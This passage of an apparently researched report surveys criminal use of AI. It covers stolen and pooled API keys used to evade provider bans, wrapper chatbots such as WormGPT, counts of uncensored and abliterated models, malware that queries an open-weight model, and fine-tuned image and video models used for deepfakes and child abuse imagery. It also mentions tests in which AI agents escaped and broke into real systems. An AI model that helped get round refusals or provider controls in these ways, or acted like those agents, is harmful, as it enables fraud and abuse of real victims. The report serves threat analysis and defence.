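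In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes similar methods among hacking groups linked to China. One group tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used relay software that can pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. These groups were tied to state interests, but the software is also available to ordinary criminals. Pooling makes account bans much less effective, because a reseller that spreads requests evenly over 50 accounts loses only 2% of its capacity when one is closed. Google's answer is to look for the network infrastructure that such relays use, so that a provider can find the accounts together.

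Brokers sell to people who do not want to set any of this up. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one forum user offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertising cheap access to several models. Both were new to the forums but soon attracted interest and endorsements. Sophos does not report buying from either, and forum endorsements are easy to fake. It also found that many buyers needed help with basic setup, so a key alone would be of little use to them. Since January 2026, it found, more people had been advertising for specialists to run AI on their behalf.

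Kirk reports discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. The reseller can offer them because someone else pays for the usage. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organization had been charged nearly $1 million by the time it contained the fraud.

How long stolen access lasts seems to vary enormously. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a search for AI keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Of 647 keys, about 99.5% no longer worked, but many of the files were old, and providers probably scan the same collection for exposed keys. A freshly stolen key can work for much longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who stole AI keys during intrusions and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations,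 including a French retail chain.

Stolen access hides the offender behind a victim's name and payment card, which makes an investigation harder. But an offender with a stolen Claude key depends on Claude as much as one who pays for it. The provider still receives the requests, and the model's refusals still apply. Providers can also act without banning the victim. According to Okta, some log affected users out and remove their stored cards.

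### Several providers at once

Having a second provider reduces dependence on any one company. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* gives an unusually detailed example. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators found plans, victims' details and source code that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server.

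The files indicated that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, which Amazon does not name. The attacker relied mostly on one, using it to write tools and plan attacks, and turned to the other for help moving through a particular network after breaking in. Once, the attacker gave an AI service a victim's complete internal network layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

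Each provider would have seen only part of the campaign, and losing one might have slowed the attacker without stopping the attacks. But AWS does not report that the attacker changed providers after a refusal or a ban. The files show that the attacker used different providers for different tasks, which is weaker evidence that one could replace another than a switch would be.

The campaign also did not depend on brilliant advice. The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages exposed to the internet, and mostly failed when a target required anything more difficult. AI seems to have mainly increased the scale of the campaign, by letting someone of modest ability write a large set of tools.

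Kriminal offers its models more like a range of products. Besides Grok and Claude, it offers Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many makers' models. If xAI closed Kriminal's account, the operators would already have other models connected.

### Whether sellers need commercial models

Trend Micro argues that malicious developers "have little choice" but to misuse commercial models, because models run on an offender's own hardware cannot match what the big providers offer. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which describes the market at the end of 2025, also finds it consolidating around services that exploit commercial platforms.

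In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best commercial ones. But they can be good enough for most of what these services sell, and they are far better than the ones Trend Micro had in mind. Xanthorox fits the argument about quality poorly. If Trend Micro was right that it ran on Gemini Pro 1.0, a model from December 2023, the seller was charging $300 a month for something that free open-weight models had overtaken by 2024, so quality was probably not the reason Xanthorox stayed on Google's servers.

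Cost is a more likely reason. If a server that can run a large open-weight model rents for $15 an hour, it costs $10,800 over 30 days, no matter how few people use it. Kriminal claimed on its homepage about 18,400 messages in total, which would bring in $1,840 at 10 cents each. A service that small is much better off paying for each answer.

The evidence suggests that commercial models work better for demanding tasks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking offender called Trim, who was posting about Claude on a forum in March and marketing an AI hacking platform by June. Fishbein rates the models behind underground services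 at three out of five for capability and the best commercial models at five. These scores are one researcher's judgment, but they are consistent with these cases.

There are also signs of a move away from tools that call commercial models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, finds that individual offenders increasingly run automated tools on their own machines and have less need for underground services. Cisco Talos watched one offender switch from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the offender's task. Sophos reports that in April a forum user was promoting Metatron, a free security-testing assistant that works with a locally run model.

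None of this establishes how common local use is. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly published models with labels such as "uncensored", which were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. But hobbyists and researchers download such models too, and one person can account for many downloads.

The phrase "little choice" is therefore too strong. Offenders who want an agent to work through a difficult intrusion have good reason to prefer the best commercial models. For phishing emails and simple scripts, sellers in late 2026 have plenty of alternatives, and many probably stay with commercial models because they are cheap and easy to use. Renting an open-weight model, as Kriminal does with Llama, is nearly as convenient, but the hosting company can still inspect the requests and close the account. To avoid that, the seller has to run the model on hardware that nobody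 else controls.

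## Criminal tools built on open-weight models

WormGPT, the first criminal chatbot to become widely known, went on sale on Hack Forums in mid-2023. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that WormGPT reportedly used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released GPT-J in 2021 for anyone to download, so no company could switch it off.

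### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained GPT-J further on confidential data, with an emphasis on malware. The data allegedly included malicious code, descriptions of exploits and phishing templates. No outsider seems to have examined the data, the altered parameters or the server. Researchers who tested WormGPT got fluent phishing emails from it, but a model can write a convincing email without training on malware.

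GPT-J never had trained refusals, although Unit 42 says WormGPT's training "ensured" that it lacked ethical guardrails. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues count GPT-J among the earliest uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Plain GPT-J only continues the text it receives, so somebody probably had to train it to hold a conversation. Ordinary chat transcripts would have been enough for that.

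WormGPT's developer closed the service, citing bad publicity. Nobody seems to have compared the code WormGPT wrote with code from a chat-trained GPT-J before then, so it is unclear whether training on malware data improved its code.

Later sellers reused the WormGPT name, but not necessarily the original model. Cato Networks traced one WormGPT to Grok and another to Mixtral. A third, WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 27, 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its developers neither confirm nor deny that they trained a model. When Unit 42 asked for a program to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, WormGPT 4 wrote a script that Unit 42 calls functional. It also wrote a ransom note.

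Unit 42 describes WormGPT 4 as "purpose-built", but its tests show only that the tool answers criminal requests. A commercial model with a good jailbreak prompt might have given the same answers. The sellers also offered the full source code, which would probably have shown whether the tool was purpose-built, but Unit 42 does not report buying it.

Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free tool whose creator says it is a custom-built model. Setup on Linux often took less than five minutes, which is enough time to install a small program that sends requests elsewhere but hardly enough to download and run a large model. The creator's weekly report to users also covers operating expenses and developments involving "Grok / Claude". KawaiiGPT is therefore probably a wrapper, although Unit 42 does not identify its base model.

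### The leaked Mistral service

The evidence is much better for the leaked service built on an ordinary Mistral model, because researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO University could read its source code for their December 2026 study. The service had about 200 paying customers. If each paid once, at the $60 to $700 the researchers found across this market, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000.

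Customers got little more than the retelling of public material that Kommersant described. The seller had not built the advertised port scanner, which checks what services a computer exposes to the network, although free programs have done this without AI since the 1990s.

The software probably looked up relevant security articles and gave them to the model with the customer's question, a common design. If so, the specialist knowledge came from the articles, and another open-weight model could have replaced Mistral without customers noticing much difference.

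The Russian technology site CNews tags its story "Mistral-7B", the name of a small model from 2023. The tag is weak evidence, but a model of that size would fit what the service did. The same Russian study estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after five to 13 months. A seller in 2026 could therefore have downloaded a far stronger model, but this seller apparently did not need one.

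### Counting uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, is the largest study of the models available to such sellers. By June 2024, Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models. Installing them one after another, at a minimum of ten minutes each, would take more than 13 years. The researchers instead inferred which models were uncensored from each model's description and from the models and datasets used to make it.

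Researchers collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". They also collected 1,309 associated datasets and drew a graph connecting each model or dataset to the ones it came from. These links help when a model's description does not mention safeguards. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not mention them, but it says the developer used a dataset known to contain harmful material. When the researchers tested the model, it answered 93% of harmful requests.

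A program called UFinder made these inferences across the whole graph. It turned each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, then combined the lists of connected models and datasets:

*h*′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ *W* *h*ᵤ

Here *h*ᵤ is the list for a neighbour *u*, *W* is a grid of numbers that the program learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight the program gives that neighbour when assessing model *v*. The weights add up to 1. If a model has two neighbours with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its new list mostly reflects the first. Finally, the program uses the new list to label the model censored or uncensored.

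UFinder was trained on 1,218 censored and 1,218 uncensored models. In cross-validation, it labelled 98.9% of the models correctly, compared with 74% for a keyword search and 85% for a language model that read the descriptions. These figures probably overstate UFinder's accuracy. The censored examples came from official organizations that described their safety training, while the uncensored ones came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "uncensored" tag. Models between those extremes are harder to classify. Even in this test, UFinder misclassified Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because its description warns about unpredictable output.

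UFinder labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models uncensored. The researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The 84 labelled uncensored answered 69% of the requests without a recognizable refusal, compared with 23% for the 22 labelled censored. For requests about malware, the rates were 89% and 30%. The researchers concluded that all 84 labels were right. However, the sample can't be used to estimate the error rate for all 11,598, because the researchers chose equal numbers of models from each of four development methods and then added the models those were derived from.

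### What the total includes

The researchers identified 8,647 of the 11,598 models as compressed copies of others on the list, nearly all made by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many home computers. Compression helps an offender who cannot afford a server, but it does not create a new uncensored model. Without the compressed copies, the total falls to 2,951.

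Training or fine-tuning produced 1,620 models. Merging, which combines the parameters of several models, produced 744, and abliteration, which weakens a model's tendency to refuse without retraining it, produced 548. Some models fell into more than one group. Among the 562 trained or fine-tuned models whose developers disclosed their method, 523 used low-compute methods that train only a small number of parameters, chiefly LoRA and a variant of it.

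The total also includes plain base models. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded "uncensored" model on the list, is the original that Mistral published. It fits the definition because Mistral did not train it to refuse requests, but nobody had modified it to answer harmful ones, and many developers build ordinary products on it. GPT-Neo-125m is also in the top ten, though it is so small that it could hardly write a usable phishing email.

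Plain base models can also inflate the total through their descendants, because UFinder uses a model's ancestry to classify it. The researchers inferred that Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 was probably uncensored because it came from Mistral-7B-v0.1 and because its training data omitted refusals. They give no total that excludes both the plain base models and the descendants listed only because of their ancestry, so it is hard to say how many models this affects.

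The effect on downloads is much clearer. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, for a total of about 179 million. Seven releases by Mistral and EleutherAI, all in the top ten, account for 72.6 million of those downloads, or about 40%.

Even without these seven, downloads would be a poor measure of crime, since a seller with thousands of customers needs only one copy. "Uncensored" can also mean something unrelated to crime. The second most liked model on the list, r1-1776, is the American company Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1, retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

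The origins of the models are clearer for some than for others. Only 5,294 of the 11,598 came with configuration files showing their architecture, or internal design:

| Architecture | Models | Share of those with files |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2,820 | 53% |
| Mistral | 1,158 | 22% |
| Qwen2 | 553 | 10% |
| Others | 763 | 14% |

Meta's share is probably smaller than the Llama figure suggests, because other companies have used the same architecture for models they trained themselves. The mix may also be different among the models without files.

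Sexual content was much more common than hacking. Using developers' own tags and descriptions, Lin and colleagues linked 3,446 models to sexual or other "not safe for work" role-play and 413 (3.6% of the total) to offensive cybersecurity. Some of the 413 are surely for security professionals who test their clients' defences.

### Where the models turn up

Lin and colleagues also looked for applications that use these models. They began with 853 web services from AI directories and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify underlying models for 65 of these, and 52 of those 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered hacking help or malicious code. Some offered more than one of these.

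MythoMax-L2-13b was the most used uncensored model, appearing in 18 applications, followed by lzlv_70b in ten and dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b in six. MythoMax descends from Llama 2, and both date from 2023, so MythoMax was about two years old when the researchers finished collecting models in July 2025. Many operators evidently saw little need for the newest base model, at least for role-play.

Most of the 52 services would also keep running if they lost any one model. About 79% used more than one, and 71% offered at least one censored or closed model as well. But these services advertised openly and most sold adult entertainment, so they are weak evidence about how fraud gangs or malware writers choose their models.

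The forums provide more direct evidence of crime, but the numbers there are much smaller. The researchers found 32 listings on Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums that referred to uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the paid services, recommending 60 different models in total. One shared a script for a homemade "DarkGPT" and suggested four models that could run it. Anyone who followed that advice wouldn't need to pay a seller, so there would be no subscription for investigators to find.

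Removing the models from Hugging Face would not take them all out of circulation, because the researchers found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on five other hosting sites. Hugging Face had marked 1,916 as not suitable for all audiences, but that label does not prevent downloads.

### The services of 2026

The base model is usually unknown for the services that researchers have described in 2026. A seller who began advertising Luciferus on the Exploit forum on August 24 claims that it runs on its own model with 120 billion parameters. The size is weak evidence for this, because anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about as large. According to Markovic, Sophos could not verify the claim and believes, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen. Qwen's standard chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. If Sophos is right, the seller either removed those refusals or, more easily,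 used a version from which someone else had already removed them.

Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian, but the researchers did not run the code. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* presents the service as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime, which may be true, but one untested program is weak evidence for it. The forum advertisement also offers a private model trained on the buyer's own data, though the seller's website does not mention this option. If anyone has bought such a model, it would be a true criminal fine-tune.

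*‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports on another service, MessiahGPT, which the security company Trellix found while researching underground markets. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the sellers present it as a separate model and offer 50 free requests, followed by subscriptions from $8 a month. Trellix could not confirm the sellers' claims about its origin or design. The low price would fit either a small open-weight model or a wrapper around a cheap commercial one.

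Trellix also described APEX AI, one version of which cost $100 a month. The customer enters a target's web domain, and the tool supposedly plans an attack, up to installing ransomware, and suggests the commands. Trellix could not confirm all of these abilities, and the base model has not been identified. Customers can install APEX AI on their own servers. This supposedly prevents an outside provider from blocking them, but it works only if the model runs there too, because software on a private server can still send every request to a commercial model.

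How well products like APEX AI work may depend more on their tooling than on their base model. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* finds that most forum tools for automating a whole attack use open-source platforms made for penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with permission. These tools produce step-by-step plans that do not always work, and an operator who cannot interpret the output is likely to get stuck.

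AI models can now carry out attacks autonomously, although BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, also concludes that even the most advanced cannot. Positive Technologies and ITMO found autonomous or nearly autonomous action in five of 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. Not all five were crimes, since they included legal searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which agents escaped and broke into real systems.

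Trellix confirmed that DarkGPT, a service its creators promote on Russian-language Telegram channels, works, but could not tell whether it was a fine-tune or a wrapper. The name doesn't help settle this, because the service that failed in January 2024 and the homemade tool on Hack Forums were also called DarkGPT.

A seller may not need to run an uncensored model itself. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports on a company that openly sells access to one. A criminal service that relied on this company would again depend on a host, but one with less interest in refusing requests.

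### Malware that queries a model

Some malware sends requests to an open-weight model while running on a victim's computer. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LameHug, a program that attackers had emailed to government officials. LameHug sent built-in written descriptions of its tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, and ran the Windows commands that the model returned. The commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

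LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so a hosting company could have cut off its access even though the model was free to download. It did not obviously need an uncensored model, because a request for a command that lists a computer's files looks much like one a system administrator would make. The tasks were fixed in advance, so the attackers could have written the commands themselves, but using a model may have made the program harder for antivirus software to recognize.

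PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, did not rely on a company to host its model. It wrote its scripts with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using software that runs models on private machines. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, so it showed that the design could work but was not a case of criminal use. The model takes up more than 10 gigabytes, so an attacker would probably keep it on a separate server and have the malware connect to that.

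### What criminal training adds

Very few criminal text tools have turned out to be fine-tuned on criminal data, and there is no direct evidence that any of the tools below were.

| Tool | Base model | Evidence of training on criminal data |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, reportedly | Creator's claim |
| WormGPT (xzin0vich) | Mixtral, probably | Researcher's inference |
| WormGPT (keanu) | Grok, probably | None |
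| WormGPT 4 | Unknown | None |
| KawaiiGPT | Unknown | None |
| Leaked service | Mistral | None |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | None |
| MessiahGPT | Unknown | None |
| APEX AI | Unknown | None |
| DarkGPT (2026) | Unknown | None |

Some of these tools could still be fine-tunes, but researchers have examined the code of only one, the leaked service, and it was not a fine-tune.

The better-documented models fine-tuned for hacking are published openly. The company WhiteRabbitNeo has released several models for offensive cybersecurity and runs a web application that uses them. Lin and colleagues also found this application in forum listings, so offenders can get a specialized model without training one.

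In their tests, the 12 further-trained or fine-tuned models sampled answered 78% of harmful requests, while the models they came from answered 21%. Abliteration, which requires no criminal training data, had a similar effect, raising the rate from 13% to 68%. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers at 4.4 out of 5 for the trained or fine-tuned models and 4.3 for the abliterated ones. Each group had only 12 models, and the base models differed, so the gap between the two methods may not reflect a real difference.

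Both methods clearly made models more willing to answer. The researchers did not check whether the malicious code ran or the scams fooled anyone, so a model could score highly for an answer that was alarming but useless. The results therefore don't show whether criminal data also makes models more skilled.

The study tested only one specialized fine-tune in detail, HitlerGPT, a free program that imitates Hitler using a small model fine-tuned on his speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while GPT-4.1 nano and a small Qwen model refused more than 90%. Its base model, Pythia-410m, might have answered just as often without the added training. Pythia-410m was already on the list of uncensored models, and Lin and colleagues did not report testing it on its own.

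## Fine-tuned image and video models in sexual abuse and deepfake crime

Fine-tuned models are rare among criminal text tools but common among criminal image tools, because base models meet the needs of fraudsters better than those of people making sexual deepfakes. A fraudster needs an email that a stranger will believe, and most models can write one. Someone making sexual deepfakes usually wants to depict a particular person, perhaps a classmate or an actor, but a base model hasn't learned what most individuals look like and may also be bad at sexual images. Further training can address both limitations.

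Offenders often leave much of that training to others. Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, describes the process in its case study *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). A company releases a base model, and hobbyists, who may have no criminal purpose, train it further on adult sexual images. Offenders then use the hobbyists' version, in some cases adding a LoRA trained on images of real abuse.

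Image offenders depend more on a particular base model than sellers of text tools do. A LoRA is tied to its base model, so each one that people share makes the old base more attractive. An offender who switched models would have to replace their collection of LoRAs, whereas the seller of a criminal chatbot can switch by rewriting a system prompt.

### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the largest count of such models. It covers every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four in five were LoRAs. The tag was used loosely, since one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model,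 but one account had shared 975.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 models by hand, all versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, the two most popular open-weight image families. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month, so people making deepfakes evidently move to a new base model when it suits them better.

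It is harder to tell how many of these models people used to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw". Civitai's rules banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. The count also leaves out privately shared models, and someone who downloads a model could make no images with it or thousands.

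### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of the few hotlines in the world permitted to search for child sexual abuse imagery. It published its first report on AI in October 2023. That year it identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025). The paper treats the arrival of open-weight image models in 2021–2022 as the turning point. In 2024 the IWF reported that one offender had shared fine-tuned models of 128 victims.

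The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) concludes that open-weight models "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders. People can run these models privately, where no company can moderate their use. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which could generate likenesses of known victims. This is good evidence about people who use such forums but weaker evidence about other offenders, because someone who misuses a commercial app has no reason to post there.

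Fine-tuning may also be becoming less necessary. According to the same report, some newer models can imitate a particular child convincingly without added training. If that becomes common, offenders' capabilities will depend less on old collections of LoRAs and more on the choice of base model.

The latest counts show a large shift from still images to video:

| Realistic AI-generated abuse imagery | 2024 | 2025 |
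|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | about 6,990 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,010 | 8,029 |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the numbers of reports and videos and the 2025 total. The other figures follow from its two-year total of 15,036. An image is "realistic" if British law treats it like a photograph. Analysts found another 82 criminal items in 2025, such as drawings and cartoons, that fall under a separate law.

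The Internet Watch Foundation's headline figure, a 26,385% rise in videos, is correct but starts from only 13 videos. The combined total of videos and still images rose by only about 14%, and still images fell by about a third. Analysts believe some offenders moved from stills to video as open-weight video models became available in 2025. But the foundation also says its numbers depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so a shift in its own searches could explain part of the change.

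Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in Category A, the most severe of three legal categories, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The counts of AI-generated material are probably too low, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. They can miss more of these items as realism improves.

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint paper by Stanford and Thorn, warned early that offenders were using open-weight image models to make child sexual abuse material. In June 2023, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities. When Thorn updated the analysis in 2024, the share was still about 1%, but the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%.

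### Stable Diffusion and its filtered version

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, in August 2022. Runway ML, which had worked on the model with academic researchers, released version 1.5 that October. The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. It included pornography, and Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) established that it also included child sexual abuse imagery. The Forbes account in the AI Incident Database reports more than 3,000 suspected items.

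Removing those items would not have been enough. An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse imagery without having seen any. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, concluded that an open model's developers should "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," in a message to users quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

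For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automated filter to remove adult images from the training data. Many users were angry, and one later wrote on Reddit that people had "abandoned" the model because it could not generate sexual content. Users also complained because it was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating living artists. Fortune (2022) attributes those two changes to how the model processed requests, not to the filter.

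Stability AI partly conceded within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer harmless pictures.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared what people on Civitai did with three generations of the model. They counted models with a sexual-content tag, and search results for sexual images under three search terms:

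| Version | Adult images in training data | Models tagged sexual | Other models (approx.) | Sexual image results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 75,700 | Over 179,000 |
| 2.x | Mostly filtered out | 186 | 930 | 128 |
| XL (July 2023) | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 27,600 | At least 300,000 |

The filter's effect looks smaller when sexual models are compared with other models. The number of sexual models fell by 99.5% between versions 1.x and 2.x, but the number of other models, calculated from the researchers' published ratios, also fell by almost 99%. People barely used version 2.x for anything. If it had attracted sexual models at the same rate as version 1.x, there would have been about 460 of them instead of 186, so the filter may have cut the rate by more than half. The rest of the fall reflects the model's general unpopularity, which the filter surely helped cause.

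The entry for XL is also an inference. The model's technical report does not discuss sexual content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues conclude from the surge in sexual use that Stability AI had resumed including it. If they are right, the company filtered sexual content out of its training data for about eight months.

Offenders kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the filtered version came out. Two years after that release, in late 2024, Thorn reported that models built on 1.5 were still the most popular means of making child sexual abuse imagery in dark-web communities. Version 1.5 already did what offenders wanted, it ran on their own machines, and hobbyists had built a large collection of fine-tunes for it.

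### Removing version 1.5

In December 2023 the Stanford researchers called for the withdrawal of models built on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. The main copy of version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until about August 2024. It disappeared after David Evan Harris and David Willner, who were writing an essay on the subject, contacted some of the organizations behind the model. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model. Thorn thinks Runway ML probably did, but nobody has confirmed this.

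The removal seems to have changed very little. Other hosting sites did not remove the model, and anyone who already had a copy kept it. Hawkins and colleagues, using data up to December 2024, report more than 3 million downloads of version 1.5 a month on Hugging Face alone, so another copy must have replaced the first. Most of those downloads were presumably for ordinary purposes. Nobody appears to have measured offenders' use before and after the removal, so a small effect is possible.

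Filtering a new model therefore does little while an older, adequate one is still available. It is unclear from this case whether filtering would have worked if Stability AI had done it from the start, because version 1.5 was freely available and offenders had no need to overcome version 2's filter. Thorn suspects that even filtering version 1.5 would have had a limited effect, since hobbyists could have trained the sexual content back in.

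Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support for this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They tested the other option in Mostaque's choice, removing pictures of children from the training data. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. In a collection with 100 million such pictures, it would miss 6 million.

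The filtered models were harder to misuse, but a user could still get the stand-in image within 12 attempts with high probability. Further training removed that protection, and it could restore the missing concept even when the filtering had been perfect. The filtered models also got worse at innocent subjects, such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to commercial models and none to open-weight ones.

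Kamachee and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering out sexual content, because it forces a would-be abuser to do extra work or find someone who has done it. The two views are compatible, since a committed offender on a dark-web forum will do the work or download the result, while a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not. Teenagers made up more than 80% of the people arrested in South Korea's 2024 deepfake crisis, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

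Hosting sites can also remove fine-tunes without removing the base model. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new rules and payment processors. Users then organized to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another mainstream site, which left some up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The ban worked poorly, but the re-uploaded models were only about one in seven of the "Celebrity" models that the Oxford researchers had counted. Many of the others surely survive in archives and on private computers, where fewer people will come across them.

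Legislators have started trying to ban the fine-tuned models themselves. A British bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. It was still before the House of Lords when the IWF published its report in March 2026. The European Union was negotiating a similar ban, and no US federal law explicitly covered such models. Such a ban would let police bring a charge when they find a model on a seized computer, but would not help them work out whose computers to seize.

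### Whether video models reopened the problem

Filtering Stable Diffusion 2 did little to limit the creation of still images, because version 1.5 remained available and Stable Diffusion XL and Flux gave people better bases than version 2. For video, nobody had an adequate older model to fall back on in 2023. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing. Filtering the first good open-weight video models might therefore have achieved more than filtering Stable Diffusion 2 did.

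Kamachee and colleagues took the ten most downloaded families of open-weight video models in October 2025 and searched for their names in six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual. Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual forums and 40% in the general ones. Wan also accounted for 62% of the sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of the other video models there.

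Wan complicates the case for filtering training data. Alibaba stated, in a single sentence, that it had scored all of the model's training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It did not answer the researchers' questions. The published evidence doesn't show whether the filter was weak or whether it worked until hobbyists trained the content back in.

Wan's general popularity also seems to be a large part of why people chose it for sexual videos. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that the researchers could attribute to a model, and 91% of the non-sexual ones. All of these figures cover sexual content in general, much of which may involve no real person, so they are only a rough guide to abuse.

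Most of the other developers published little or nothing about safeguards, although the report on one model, Cosmos, described tests for sexual content and child sexual abuse imagery. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the technical reports for the ten families mentioned testing whether further training could restore sexual content, although most misuse of these models happens through such training. Some defences exist, including an experimental method that made an image model resist up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images while still letting it learn from harmless ones. A determined person could presumably keep retraining the model beyond that point, and the method would not affect models already on people's computers.

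The problem had never gone away for images, and newer models extended it to video while developers still had a chance to limit it there. That chance has probably passed for video of the present quality, because the 2025 models now have the same role for video that version 1.5 had for images.

### Commercial image services

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion, and could also produce nearly photorealistic pictures. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, filtered the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale. The two models were similar in age and quality, so the difference in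 abuse probably came mostly from how the companies released them.

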